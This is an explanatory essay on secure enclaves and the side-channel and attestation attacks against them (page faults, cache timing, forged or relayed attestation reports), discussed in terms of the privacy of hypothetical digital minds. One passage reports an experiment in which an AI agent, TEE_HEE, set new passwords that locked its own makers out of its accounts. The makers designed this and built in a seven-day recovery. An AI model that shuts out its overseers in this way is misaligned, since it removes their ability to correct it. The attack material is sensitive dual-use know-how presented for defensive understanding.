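# Side-channel attacks on secure enclaves and the privacy of digital minds hosted in them

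## What secure enclaves promise and what a digital mind would ask of them

A secure enclave uses a processor's hardware to isolate a running program from the rest of the machine, so that not even the machine's operator should be able to read or alter what happens inside. Companies mostly use enclaves to process sensitive data on computers they rent from cloud providers. In a side-channel attack, the attacker gets around this isolation by measuring physical or timing effects of the computation, such as how long a step takes or which parts of memory it accesses, and inferring the secret data from them.

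A digital mind is a mind that runs as software, whether an emulated human brain or an AI system with thoughts worth protecting. Some people hope that such a mind could also run in an enclave and keep its thoughts private from its host, whoever controls the machine it runs on. Nobody knows for certain whether any digital minds exist yet. Security researchers have tested enclaves on ordinary programs, so any claim about minds is an inference from those tests.

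Without an enclave, the host has almost total control over the software it runs. It can read a program's memory while the program runs, copy the program, change its data, or restart it from an earlier saved state. Sandberg (2014) argues in *Ethics of brain emulations* that anyone with access to the system could erase or change emulated people, or illicitly copy them without their ever detecting it.

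Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, turned this into an argument about dependence. On the definition he starts from, one being is vulnerable to another when it lacks something it needs to flourish, can get it only from the other, and the other is free to withhold it. Small children are in that position, but they grow out of it. An emulation with the mental powers of an adult might stay in it for its entire existence. Chomanski treats vulnerability as a matter of degree, so that it shrinks when there are more independent suppliers of what the being needs, or when the supplier has less discretion. An enclave, if it works, acts on discretion: some things that the host could do at will become things it cannot do. (Whether brain emulation is possible at all is in dispute. Chomanski assumes only that the chances are high enough to be worth thinking about.)

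### The parts of a computer that matter here

A processor core is the part of a chip that carries out instructions. A server chip has many cores, which can run different customers' programs at the same time. Most of a program's data sits in memory, on separate modules plugged into the circuit board. Fetching data from there is slow, so the chip keeps copies of recently used data in caches, which are small, fast stores on the chip. Data enters and leaves a cache in 64-byte blocks called lines. Two programs that share a cache compete for room in it, and one can often tell from the timing of its own accesses that the other has pushed its data out.

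Operating systems hand out memory in blocks called pages, typically of 4,096 bytes. Each program uses its own private addresses, which the processor translates into physical locations using a page table. A cloud server adds a hypervisor, the software that runs and schedules virtual machines. It lets several complete operating systems share one physical computer, each behaving as if it had the computer to itself.

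*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes how the processor, the hypervisor and the customer's operating system interact. The processor translates every address twice. The customer's operating system controls the first translation and the hypervisor controls the second, so the hypervisor decides which physical page holds which piece of the customer's data. When the second translation fails, or the customer's system needs outside help, the processor stops the virtual machine and hands control to the hypervisor, which handles the request and resumes the virtual machine. This happens millions of times per second. In an ordinary virtual machine, the hypervisor can read every register (the core's innermost storage) at each stop, and all memory at any time.

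### How an enclave shuts the host out

An enclave must let the hypervisor schedule programs and assign memory without letting it see the enclave's contents. AMD's processors keep a table recording which virtual machine owns each page of memory, and check it on memory accesses. The hypervisor can still try to swap one page for another or put back old data, but according to Asad and colleagues each attempt triggers a fault that the virtual machine can catch. Intel puts a software module between the hypervisor and the virtual machine. The module runs in a processor mode closed to the hypervisor and, according to Intel's white paper *Intel Trust Domain Extensions*, saves and then clears the registers before it returns control to the hypervisor. A one-bit tag on every cache line marks whether the data belongs to an enclave, and if the host's software reads a line that does, it gets a fixed, meaningless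 pattern.

Encryption protects the data once it leaves the chip. An engine in the memory controller encrypts everything sent to the memory modules and decrypts it on the way back, using a separate key for each virtual machine. The hypervisor never holds these keys. Inside the chip, including in its caches, the data stays in plain text (Intel, 2026). A core can only compute on readable data, so while a program is running, its secrecy depends on the chip keeping its users apart, which the encryption doesn't help with.

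Attestation lets someone check remotely what software an enclave is running. The chip measures the software the enclave started with and signs a report of it with a key held in the hardware. The report identifies the software, but the person checking must already know whether that software deserves trust.

### SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP

The industry calls the processor features that create enclaves trusted execution environments (TEEs). Attoresi, writing for the European Data Protection Supervisor, dates Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) to 2015 and AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV) to 2017. Cheng, Ozga and colleagues (2023) at IBM Research compare Intel's newer technology with similar designs from AMD, IBM and Arm, and for the open RISC-V architecture.

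SGX encloses a single program or part of one, leaving everything else on the machine outside, including the operating system. Intel has advertised this as the smallest trust boundary among its products. A smaller boundary helps because less code inside means fewer places for a mistake. However, programmers have to adapt their software, deciding which parts go inside and working within the limits of the space.

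Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP enclose a whole virtual machine, including its operating system and programs, which is then usually called a confidential virtual machine. According to Singh's *SEV-SNP Overview*, AMD's original SEV kept memory confidential, its successor SEV-ES did the same for registers, and SEV-SNP added protection against a hypervisor that modifies or replays memory. Existing software runs in a confidential virtual machine with little or no change. That would probably make it the choice for a digital mind, which is likely to be a very large program with a good deal of supporting software. But the mind would then have to trust a complete operating system, and any flaw in that system could expose the mind from within.

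The choice is narrowing anyway, because Intel announced on 9 October 2026 that its coming Diamond Rapids server chips would be the last to have SGX and that it would concentrate on TDX (Tom's Hardware, *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*). Those chips are due in 2027 (Roach 2026, *Intel Diamond Rapids shows signs of life in SC26 demo*). Intel will continue to support existing SGX machines, including with security updates, into the early 2030s. Antipov (2026), in *Конец эпохи SGX* ("The end of the SGX era"), attributes the decision to the work of adapting programs, which is tolerable for a small critical component but hard to justify across thousands of virtual servers. He also warns that TDX does not reproduce everything SGX did, and that organisations which used SGX to verify one specific component will have to rethink their design. LeMagIT's *Processeurs : Intel annonce la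 fin de son chiffrement historique* (2026) presents the move as an implicit admission, after nine years, that AMD had made the better choice for cloud hosts.

Intel had earlier indicated that it would keep SGX on servers. When it launched TDX with its fourth-generation Xeon chips, SecurityWeek reported that the new feature was not a replacement for SGX. Intel stated on a support page that it had no plans to deprecate SGX on its Xeon Scalable server processors, and it described servers as "full steam ahead" in a post confirming its retreat from SGX on personal computers. The reversal looks like an ordinary change of plans rather than bad faith, but a mind that had settled in an SGX enclave because of those statements would now have a few years to move out. TDX is also affected, because in the design described in Intel's white paper, an SGX enclave signs the attestation reports for TDX machines.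 Chips without SGX will need another arrangement.

Much development effort now goes into hardware beyond the main processor. AI systems do most of their computing on graphics chips, so a confidential virtual machine that passed its data to an unprotected graphics chip would protect very little. Antipov reports that Intel is extending TDX to attached devices, under the name TDX Connect, and working with Nvidia to align the protections of processors and graphics chips.

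### What must stay secret, and from whom

Anyone judging an enclave for a mind has to settle this before looking at a single attack, because "secure" means little without a named harm and a named adversary. Five harms cover most of what the philosophers and the engineers worry about:

- Reading thoughts: seeing the contents of the mind's memory as it runs.
- Copying: taking enough of its state to run the mind, or question it, somewhere else.
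- Rewinding: restoring an earlier state, so that the mind loses whatever came after and the host can try the same conversation again. Schwitzgebel and Garza, whom Chomanski quotes, list the return to a save point among the "godlike powers" of whoever runs a simulated world.
- Altering: changing memories, moods or dispositions directly.
- Inferring from outside: working out what the mind is thinking from side channels, without reading its memory at all.

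The possible adversaries differ mainly in what they can access. Another customer on the same machine can do little more than run programs alongside the mind. The host's hypervisor and operating system control the mind's scheduling and assign its memory. A technician can open the case and attach equipment. The vendor designed the chip and signs its low-level code. A state can act through any of the others, for instance by renting a machine, ordering a host to give access, or pressuring a vendor.

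The table applies the published threat models of Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP to these cases. A threat model is the vendor's statement of which attacks a product should withstand. Intel and AMD wrote theirs with business data in mind, so applying them to digital minds is an inference. "Covered" means that the vendor designed the product to stop the attack, though it may not always succeed.

| | Reading thoughts | Copying | Rewinding | Altering | Inferring from outside |
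|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another customer | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Partly covered |
| The host's software | Covered | Covered | Covered for memory, not for storage | Covered | Mostly not covered |
| A technician with access | Partly covered | Partly covered | Not covered | Partly covered on some Intel chips | Not covered |
| A state | As for the technician, or the vendor | As for the technician, or the vendor | As for the technician, or the vendor | As for the technician, or the vendor | As for the technician, or the vendor |
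| The vendor | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted |

Storage needs its own entry because the hardware protects only what is in the enclave's memory. Ordinary software encryption has to protect whatever a mind writes to disk or sends over a network. Encryption can hide a backup's contents from the host, but the mind needs more than encryption to tell whether the backup is old.

Neither vendor offers any defence against a hypervisor that pauses a confidential virtual machine, starves it of resources or ends it, so the table omits this harm. Asad and colleagues remark that no design can enforce availability against an adversary who controls the power switch. An enclave might therefore keep a mind's thoughts private while the host alone decides whether the mind continues to exist, which is a large part of what worried Sandberg and Chomanski.

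### What Intel and AMD leave out

Intel's white paper on TDX considers two main adversaries. One, such as a malicious administrator or a compromised hypervisor, attacks purely through software. The other is an insider at the cloud company who attaches equipment to the connection between processor and memory. The paper lists fifteen common attacks and marks TDX as a mitigation for all except physical replay. In that attack, someone with access to the hardware records the contents of memory and later puts them back in the same virtual machine, which would be a form of rewinding for a mind hosted there.

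Fourteen out of fifteen is less reassuring than it sounds, because none of the fifteen is a side channel. Intel's technical paper of April 2026 also makes weaker claims about the physical attacks than the white paper did. It rates confidentiality against them as only "partial", protection against tampering as absent in one of TDX's two operating modes and partial in the other, and protection against replay as absent in both. Confidentiality is only partial because, under a given key, the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text. The encryption therefore works well against a thief who sees the memory once, but much less well against someone who can watch it change.

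AMD sets out its position on side channels in the threat-model table of its SEV-SNP white paper, which the software index Rust Digger reproduces. The rows for tracking a virtual machine through the cache, its page tables and the processor's performance counters are all blank. SEV-SNP still aims to stop certain side channels that exploit speculative execution, in which the processor runs instructions before it knows whether they are needed. That is why the table above lists partial protection against another customer.

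The blank rows describe leaks through memory access patterns. A hypervisor that cannot read a page can still find out when the program accessed it, and the order of these accesses can depend on the secret. AMD has kept this exclusion as attacks have improved. In May 2026, AMD's *TDXRay* (2026) responded to a tool that traces the memory accesses of TDX machines by page and by cache line, and classed all the techniques as known, documented and out of scope for AMD's own product. AMD's *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels* took the same position on a malicious hypervisor that exploits the processor's controls for sharing cache and memory bandwidth. Both advised programmers to use constant-time algorithms and to avoid memory accesses that depend on secrets, which means the software in the enclave has to provide the protection.

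Intel also leaves the problem to software. In its April 2026 paper, Intel acknowledges that a mechanism it added to stop untrusted software from attacking enclave memory through the cache can give an observer a more precise side channel, down to a single cache line.

Vendors treat physical attacks similarly. In October 2025 academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses an interposer, a small circuit board fitted to the memory connection, to read encrypted traffic on current server hardware. Intel responded in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the work did not change its earlier statement that such attacks are out of scope. AMD announced no mitigations in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* for another attack that needs access to the motherboard, because it also considers such attacks out of scope. The security writer Bruce Schneier objected in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025)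 that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against".

The vendors are right that an attack requiring physical access to a running machine is hard to carry out in bulk, and that a well-guarded data centre keeps most outsiders away from the hardware, but this defence works only if the data centre's owner is on the customer's side. Asad and colleagues, who defend leaving physical attacks out of the threat model, point out that the same company usually runs the hypervisor and owns the building, so a user of SEV-SNP has to trust it with the hardware while distrusting it with the hypervisor. A business worried about a rogue employee or a hacked hypervisor can accept that, but Schneier's objection seems right for a mind whose main fear is its own host.

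Not all of the exclusions are permanent. AMD's current chips can hide even the encrypted text from the hypervisor, which closes a side channel that researchers had exploited on older ones. AMD's firmware also now checks for one kind of memory tampering at start-up and records the result in the attestation report. A judgement about SEV-SNP is therefore of little use unless it concerns a particular chip with particular settings. Even then, AMD (2020) warns at the start of its white paper that each protection described is a goal the company strove for, with no guarantee that the product fully achieves it.

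The trust boundary includes the hardware vendor. Attoresi calls the manufacturer the originating source of trust in confidential computing, and Asad and colleagues describe the arrangement as trading trust in many parties for concentrated trust in one. On Chomanski's scale this has a benefit and a drawback, since the host loses discretion but the mind comes to depend on one of very few suppliers.

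### Why the security of computers bears on the danger of emulation

In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) asked what would make the arrival of brain emulation more or less catastrophic for the world. Part of their answer was that emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. They also thought, with less confidence, that it would be safer if scientists scanned brains before fully understanding them.

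The rest depends on the contest between attackers and defenders in computer security. If owners can in practice enforce their property rights over processor time, emulation looks comparatively safe. If processor time is easy to steal, emulation is more likely to destabilise geopolitics, presumably because thieves could run large numbers of emulated workers or soldiers on stolen computers. Publishing the methods and code makes emulation safer if the computers that run it can be kept secure, but may make it more dangerous if insecurity is "deep and unavoidable". Eckersley and Sandberg leaned tentatively towards the view that these computers can be secured, and so towards open development.

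Their argument makes the track record of enclaves matter for more than the comfort of individual minds, but it needs adjustment before it applies to enclaves. Property in processor time could be safe enough to keep the peace even if thoughts leaked freely, because an owner has a fair chance of noticing that somebody has taken over its machines, while a mind has almost no chance of noticing that its host is timing its memory accesses. Enclaves also protect whoever uses them. A thief could run a stolen emulation in an enclave on rented hardware, and the isolation that keeps an honest host from prying would also keep it from discovering the crime. Better enclaves might therefore help protect the privacy of minds but do little about the problem Eckersley and Sandberg raised, or even make it somewhat worse.

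### How a mind differs from a password

Enclaves usually protect secrets that can be replaced. When a password or cryptographic key leaks, its owner can issue a new one, which makes the stolen copy useless. Vendors' repairs rely on this. After fixing a flaw, Intel has the updated machines sign their attestation reports with new keys, so that customers can confirm that a machine has the fix before sending it more data. This restores trust in the machine but does not protect data that someone has already read from it. A digital mind cannot replace its memories and habits of thought after they leak. If the leak amounts to a complete copy, the copy may itself be a mind, controlled by whoever took it, and later updates to the enclave would not protect it.

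A password is also small, and few parts of a program handle it. A specialist can write those parts so that neither their timing nor their memory accesses depend on the password, as AMD advises. In a digital mind, the secret is what the mind is thinking about, and almost any step of the computation might depend on it, so the advice would apply to nearly all of the mind's code.

Many keys need to stay secret for only minutes or days, and companies replace them on a schedule. A mind may need privacy for as long as it exists, and perhaps longer if its memories involve other people. The hardware's working life is short by comparison. For example, an SGX enclave on a chip bought in 2027 would lose Intel's security updates within a few years. A long-lived mind would have to move many times, to processors that no one has yet designed or tested, and someone would have to answer the questions in the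 table again at each move.

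## Checking that a mind is running in a genuine enclave

A host could promise to run a mind in an enclave but instead run it on an ordinary machine, where the host can read everything. Attestation is meant to detect this before the mind's data arrives. The procedure below is AMD's. Intel's is similar but differs in detail, and both need someone outside the machine to do the checking.

### From measurement to key release

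When a host starts a confidential virtual machine on an AMD chip, a small separate processor on the chip, the AMD Secure Processor, takes a fingerprint of the software as it loads. It uses a hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short number that changes unpredictably if the data changes at all. As Asad and colleagues describe it, the calculation goes one page of memory at a time. If $m_{i-1}$ is the fingerprint so far, loading page $i$ produces

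$$m_i = H(m_{i-1},\ H(\text{contents}_i),\ \text{address}_i,\ \text{type}_i,\ \text{permissions}_i)$$

and the last value is the machine's measurement. Changing a single byte, or loading the same pages in a different order, gives a different measurement.

The software inside can then request a report from the Secure Processor. The report is about a kilobyte long and contains the measurement, the versions of the chip's firmware and microcode (the vendor's own updatable code), settings such as whether debugging is on, and 64 bytes of the software's choosing. The verifier (whoever is checking the enclave) normally sends a nonce, a random number used once, and checks that it appears in those bytes, so that an old report can't be reused. The software can also include the hash of a public key it has just generated, so that the verifier can encrypt a reply that only the holder of the matching private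 key can read.

The Secure Processor signs the report with a key that it derives from a secret fused into the silicon at the factory. AMD signs a certificate for that key with a key for the chip's product family, and signs the product family key's certificate with its root key. The verifier checks these signatures up to a copy of the root key that it already holds, and consults AMD's list of revoked certificates. Asad and colleagues warn against downloading the root key during the check, because someone on the network could substitute their own.

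A valid signature proves only that the report came from an AMD chip. The verifier still has to compare the report's contents with the expected values. It can predict the right measurement only if the software compiles to the same bytes every time, since a different timestamp in even one file would change the measurement.

If everything matches, the verifier releases its secrets to the enclave. For a digital mind, the important secret would be the key to its stored state. The host would keep that state encrypted on disk, so a host that failed the check could not read or run the mind.

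The measurement covers only the software present at launch, not anything loaded later from a disk or a network. A mind's memories would almost certainly come from a disk, so the measurement would identify the program that runs the mind but not the mind itself.

### Why the mind cannot check alone

A mind's only useful way to check whether its enclave is real seems to be to request a signed report, because a software simulation can't produce a signature that needs a real chip's secret. The mind could also check the processor's model number or time its own operations, but a host that simulates the processor can convincingly fake both the model number and the clock readings.

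Even then, the host can fool the mind, because the simulated processor both stores AMD's root key and runs the calculation that uses it to check the signature. The host can replace the key with its own or make the final comparison come out as a match. A mind that could do the arithmetic in its head might be harder to fool, since the host would have to find and change the right thoughts, but a host with access to all of the mind's memory could conceivably do that too.

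The host may be able to deceive the mind without tampering with anything. It could start the same software in a genuine enclave on another machine, pass the mind's nonce to it as though from an ordinary verifier, and bring back the report. The report would be recent and correctly signed, but it would show only that a genuine enclave exists somewhere, not that the mind is running in one.

This reasoning applies to any program, and nobody has tried it on a mind. An outside verifier avoids the first difficulty because the host doesn't control the verifier's computer. If the mind's stored state exists only in encrypted form and the verifier is honest and careful, the mind can take the fact that it is running as evidence that the check succeeded. But if the host ever obtained an unencrypted copy and ran it on an ordinary machine, the copy would have the same memories and would wrongly reach the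 same conclusion.

### An AI agent with its own passwords

An experiment applied these steps to TEE_HEE, an AI agent that posted on X (formerly Twitter). Phala's *Truth of AI Agent* dates its launch to 29 October 2024. According to Nous Research's *Setting Your Pet Rock Free*, the makers wanted to remove the doubt that surrounds such accounts because anyone with the password can write the posts and attribute them to the AI.

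The agent's program ran in an Intel TDX machine. The makers gave it the password to an email account. Software in the enclave used a web browser to confirm that the account had no recovery options, then generated and set a new password. It did the same with the Twitter account, linked that account to the email address, and removed any phone number, connected apps and open sessions, because the makers could have used any of these to get back in. It then obtained an access token for posting. The enclave also generated the private key to a cryptocurrency wallet and never sent it out.

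Immediately after changing the password, the program requested an attestation report with the account's name in the field for the program's own data. The makers published the source code so that anyone could rebuild the software, compare its measurement with the one in the report, and conclude that the report came from a program that had just locked its makers out. The virtual machine had no administrator login, and the makers could stop it but not look inside.

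The language model, however, ran outside the enclave. The program sent its requests through OpenRouter, a service that passes prompts on to AI models, and Nous Research acknowledged trusting that service to run them faithfully. The enclave protected the agent's passwords, its memory database and the code that repeatedly called the model, but any thinking took place on machines the report didn't cover. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) warns more generally that a boundary around one component of an agent does not automatically extend to its memory services or tools.

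The makers also programmed the enclave to print the account's credentials to a log after seven days, so that a human could take the account back. The measurement covered the code containing this feature, but a follower would have had to read the code to learn that the feature existed. The checking was for the followers' benefit, and the published procedure has no step in which the agent itself learns whether its enclave is real.

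### What a stolen signing key allows

This check depends on the signing key staying in the chip. In *SGAxe* (2020), van Schaik, Kwong and colleagues extracted SGX attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines, using a flaw that leaked data from the processor's cache. Foreshadow, an earlier attack, had also recovered such keys. The keys in *SGAxe* came from the enclave that Intel supplies for signing reports, so a customer could be exposed even if their own software had no flaws. Intel's scheme also let chips sign anonymously as members of a large group, so a verifier could not tell from a signature which machine had made it.

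A host with such a key can sign a report about an enclave that doesn't exist, filling in the expected measurement, the verifier's nonce and a public key of its own. The verifier finds a valid signature and sends back the key to the mind's stored state, encrypted with the host's public key. The host can then decrypt the mind on any computer, without breaking into the enclave that was supposed to run it. Intel responded to SGAxe with new microcode and new attestation keys, but TEE.fail later obtained a TDX signing key by tapping the memory bus.

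### AMD's versioned keys

The first generations of SEV had a related weakness, because each chip had one fixed signing key, whatever firmware it was running. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) recounts how an attacker could load old firmware with a known vulnerability, extract the key, and then sign reports that listed the newest firmware. Updating the firmware therefore didn't protect against an attacker who could load an older version.

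For SEV-SNP, AMD made the key depend on the firmware's version. Every chip has a root secret, which can be written $s_{255}$, and the chip's permanent startup code hashes it over and over:

$$s_{i-1} = H(s_i)$$

Firmware with security version $v$ receives a value made from $s_v$, which is the root secret after $255 - v$ hashes. Version 5 can compute the value for version 4 with one more hash, but it cannot feasibly compute the value for version 6, because that would require reversing a hash. The chip repeats the procedure for each layer of updatable code, starting from the previous layer's result. Only the startup code should have access to the root secret, and it erases the higher values before handing over control.

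AMD soon had to rely on this. In 2021 it disclosed a flaw in how EPYC Milan, its first generation of server chips with SEV-SNP, loads encrypted firmware. Nobody can change the startup code on a finished chip, and Milan chips still accept the old firmware, so a host can exploit the flaw for as long as the chip works. AMD stopped distributing firmware in the encrypted form and raised the version number. Shen and Qin judge that this contained the flaw soundly. A host that went back to the old firmware could run its own code on the Secure Processor, but it would have only the lowest version's key, and any verifier that required a newer version would reject it.

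Shen and Qin then broke the containment. AMD had blocked firmware from reading the fuses that hold the root secret but not from writing to them, and Shen and Qin used this write access to recover the secret in two independent ways. Since every lower value follows from $s_{255}$, they could forge reports for any firmware version, including versions AMD has not released. They did this on an EPYC 7413 processor using only software. Earlier researchers had recovered the same secret by disturbing the chip's voltage, which usually means opening the case. The software attack needs full control of the server and the ability to replace its stored firmware, both of which a host normally has.

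AMD replied that its internal expert saw no need for action because the attack depended on a flaw that was already public. That's a weak answer, since AMD designed versioned keys so that a public flaw in old firmware would stop mattering once an update was out. Asad and colleagues also describe the original flaw as patched, which is true of newer firmware but helps little when the host can choose to load the old version. The damage may be limited to Milan and its close relatives. According to Shen and Qin, AMD's Zen 4 and Zen 5 chips make an extra check that blocks the attack's entry point, and their complete attack has been shown only on Milan.

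### Connections that end at the wrong machine

A verifier can also receive a genuine report while connected to the wrong machine. Most secure internet connections use TLS, a protocol in which a server proves its identity with a certificate. Attested TLS adds an attestation report to that exchange. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) studied Intel's version and a proposed internet standard, both of which replace the certificate with the report. The verifier then learns what software is at the other end but not whose machine it is on, so an attacker can divert the connection to any server that runs the same software in an enclave.

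One compromised enclave anywhere endangers all connections of this type, so diversion matters more than it would if every enclave were sound. A Milan server whose owner had extracted its root secret would presumably be enough, so a mind could be at risk from a chip that neither it nor its host has ever used.

In a relay attack, the verifier accepts a report from a genuine machine, but the verifier's encrypted connection ends at the attacker's machine. Sardar (2026) illustrates two ways to do this. If the report contains only the verifier's nonce, the attacker passes the nonce to a genuine machine and returns that machine's report. If the report is tied to the connection's public key, the attacker needs the matching private key, which might have leaked through a bug or been available outside the enclave from the start. In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar,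 Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) modelled seven ways of tying a report to a connection while the connection is being set up. They used ProVerif, a tool that searches descriptions of protocols for possible attacks, and all seven failed.

The affected services include:

- Meta's AI, which SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) identifies as the Private Processing system for WhatsApp
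- Contrast, from Edgeless Systems
- Cocos AI, in versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2, on both AMD and Intel hardware
- several software components from Privasys

None of these hosts anything its operator describes as a mind. The researchers first alerted a vendor in October 2025, and Privasys replaced the vulnerable method in two of its components on 4 September 2026. That month Sardar and colleagues still considered Contrast and Meta's AI vulnerable. According to Sardar's talk *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, the security company Trail of Bits had already reviewed Meta's system extensively without finding the relay attacks.

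The Cocos AI flaw has a published severity score of 7.5 out of 10. Sardar and colleagues note that this is higher than the scores of several well-known attacks on the hardware, and conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in the field. The comparison may slightly overstate the relay attack's severity. The vulnerability record, OSV's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026), lists the attack as complex and dependent on first extracting the connection's temporary private key, which would take a separate security failure. A mind would still have reason to worry, because that temporary key may protect the one message that contains the key to its entire stored state.

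Sardar and colleagues recommend attesting after the connection is established and including in the report a value derived from a secret that only the two ends of that connection share. An attacker in the middle has one connection to the verifier and another to the genuine machine, each with a different secret, so a report made for one doesn't match the other. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) presents TLSLatch, a tool that ties reports to individual connections without changes to existing programs. TLSLatch also keeps the server's ordinary identity certificate, because a valid identity and a valid report are not enough if they belong to different machines.

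### What a careful verifier can still do

After Shen and Qin's result, the simplest precaution is to refuse all Milan chips. Checking the version in a Milan report no longer helps, but the product family is harder to fake because a key extracted from a Milan chip leads only to Milan certificates.

On other chips, version checks still work. A verifier should set a minimum version and require a certificate for that version. After an update, an AMD chip can run the new firmware while still signing with the previous version's key, to give AMD time to issue certificates. A host can also stay on any older version that the chip and the verifier both permit. Recent attestation reports also list which repairs were active at launch and which are active at the time of the report, so a verifier doesn't have to infer them from a version number.

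The verifier can also keep a list of known machines. AMD's usual certificates identify the individual chip, so a report from an unlisted chip would fail. This would stop a diversion to a stranger's compromised server. However, AMD also offers cloud companies a signing key whose certificates omit the chip identifier, so a mind that wanted this protection would have to insist on certificates that include it. Someone trustworthy must also compile the list. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes to guarantee which organisation a machine belongs to, and argues that this is enough to protect against diversion. That argument assumes that secrets leak only through physical attacks, which is no longer safe to assume for Milan. Other schemes go further and tie a report to a particular building.

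A list of known machines works best against outsiders. If a mind's own host has extracted the secret from a listed chip, the reports it forges will have the right identifier, a valid certificate and whatever version the verifier requires, so the verifier can't tell them from genuine ones.

Even a genuine attestation report doesn't guarantee that the mind is private. The host or a supplier could provide software with a hidden back door, and the chip would measure and sign it like any other software. The report would also look the same if an attacker broke into the virtual machine after the check, or if the host watched the mind through side channels the whole time. A report about one enclave gives no information about copies elsewhere. Whoever scanned the brain or trained the AI system probably had the mind in readable form before any enclave was involved, and attestation can't show whether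 they deleted it.

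## Closing leaks through page faults, caches and power use

A host that runs a mind in a genuine enclave can learn something about what the mind is thinking without decrypting any of its memory. The host manages the enclave's memory, running time and processor settings, and can measure a good deal by doing so.

### Page faults

A page fault occurs when a program needs a page of memory that isn't available, and the operating system or hypervisor has to supply it before the program can continue. Hosts rely on this to move little-used pages out of memory when space is short. But a host can also mark a page as unavailable while it is still in memory and wait for the fault. The host then learns the page's number and when the enclave used it, but not what the page contains.

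*Controlled-Channel Attacks* (Xu, Cui and Peinado, 2015) describes a program that greets men and women using separate functions, stored on different memory pages. The page that faults reveals the user's sex. Because the operating system causes the faults itself, the record of them contains no noise, and a single run can be enough. Earlier side-channel attacks usually had to average over many runs, which mostly limited them to stealing cryptographic keys.

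Xu and colleagues tested the idea on prototypes of two systems that protect programs from the operating system: Haven, designed for SGX, and InkTag, which relies on a trusted hypervisor. SGX chips were not yet available, so the results show what SGX's design allows, not measurements from a chip. One target was FreeType, a library that draws text. Each letter needs a different sequence of steps, so the number of faults on a few chosen pages identified the letter. When FreeType drew the whole of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, almost 40,000 words, the attack recovered the book without error in all ten runs. On Haven, the attack increased the drawing time from about 5 seconds to 19.

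Researchers tracking page faults in a spell-checker on Haven recovered 89% of a book's words exactly, using a language model to choose between words with the same pattern of page use. A program that opens JPEG images revealed outlines of the pictures, because it takes a shortcut on plain areas that causes fewer page faults.

These secrets were whole documents and pictures, processed by ordinary programs whose developers had no reason to hide how they used memory. The experiment is therefore more relevant to a digital mind than most attacks on cryptographic keys. If a mind's software handled different ideas in different parts of its memory, a record of which pages it used might reveal a lot about those ideas, but nobody knows how an emulation would arrange its contents in memory.

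The newer confidential virtual machines still have this problem. On AMD's SEV-SNP, the hypervisor controls the second translation of every address, so it can cause faults directly. On Intel's TDX, the TDX module, a trusted layer between the hypervisor and the virtual machine, controls that translation. But the hypervisor can still make the module block and unblock pages, a function meant for reclaiming memory. *Closing the Intel TDX Page Fault Side Channel*, a post on the forum of the blockchain research company Flashbots, argues that this leaves TDX open to the same page-fault attacks as SGX in 2015. The attacker's one extra task is to work out which physical pages hold which parts of the program.

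The most direct remedy is to stop the host from taking away any page whose use depends on a secret. The host would then have to set that memory aside permanently, and for a digital mind this could be most of a machine's memory. The Flashbots post suggests fixing each virtual machine's memory limit in advance so that the host never needs to reclaim pages. Only Intel could make this change, because the hardware loads only a TDX module that Intel has signed.

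An enclave could also count its page faults and stop if there were too many. However, the processor marks a page's entry in the page table when a program uses that page, as Schwarz and Gruss recount in *How Trusted Execution Environments Fuel Research on Microarchitectural Attacks*. On SGX, the operating system can read those marks and get the same information without causing any faults.

### Cache timing

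Page faults locate a memory access to within 4,096 bytes. Caches can narrow this down to a 64-byte line.

Suppose an enclave holds a table of 256 8-byte entries and looks up entry number $s$, where $s$ is secret and counting starts at zero. Eight entries fit in a cache line, so the table fills 32 lines, and the lookup brings line $\lfloor s/8 \rfloor$ into the cache. In a method called Prime+Probe, the host fills the cache with its own data, lets the enclave do the lookup, and then times how long its own data takes to read back. If only the data competing for space with line 5 is slow, because the enclave's access pushed it out, the host knows that $s$ is between 40 and 47.

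If the program later looks up $s+1$, $s+2$ and so on, the host can find the exact value of $s$. Suppose the access first moves to line 6 at $s+5$. Line 6 starts at entry 48, so $s$ must be 43. Cryptographic programs often combine a fixed secret with changing data, so repeated measurements can reveal a whole key even though each one is imprecise.

Several groups showed in 2017 that cache attacks work on SGX. In *Software Grand Exposure*, Brasser, Müller and colleagues (2017) extracted 70% of the bits of a 2,048-bit key for RSA, a widely used encryption method, by watching 300 decryptions. That was enough to work out the rest of the key. The closest earlier attack, between ordinary virtual machines, had needed tens of thousands of decryptions. In *CacheZoom*, Moghimi, Irazoqui and Eisenbarth (2017) interrupted the enclave every few memory accesses and recovered keys for AES, the standard cipher,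 from as few as ten measurements. Some software defences made their attack easier. Loading a whole table into the cache beforehand, for example, helped them follow later accesses.

Two other attacks recovered most of a key from a single run. *Leaky Cauldron on the Dark Land* (2017) reports recovering a 403-bit private key from one decryption, with 2.3% of the bits wrong. In *Malware Guard Extension* (2017), an attacking program that was itself hidden in an enclave recovered about 96% of an RSA key from one recording and the complete key from 11, in 18.5 seconds.

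Brasser and colleagues also attacked a program that indexes human DNA, which is closer to the kind of secret a mind would have. The program files every sequence of four DNA letters in a table with 256 entries of 8 bytes. The attackers watched four of the cache lines that held the table, and could tell when the genome contained a particular repeated pattern of a type that forensic laboratories use to identify people. They never interrupted the enclave, so a defence that looked for suspicious interruptions would have missed the attack.

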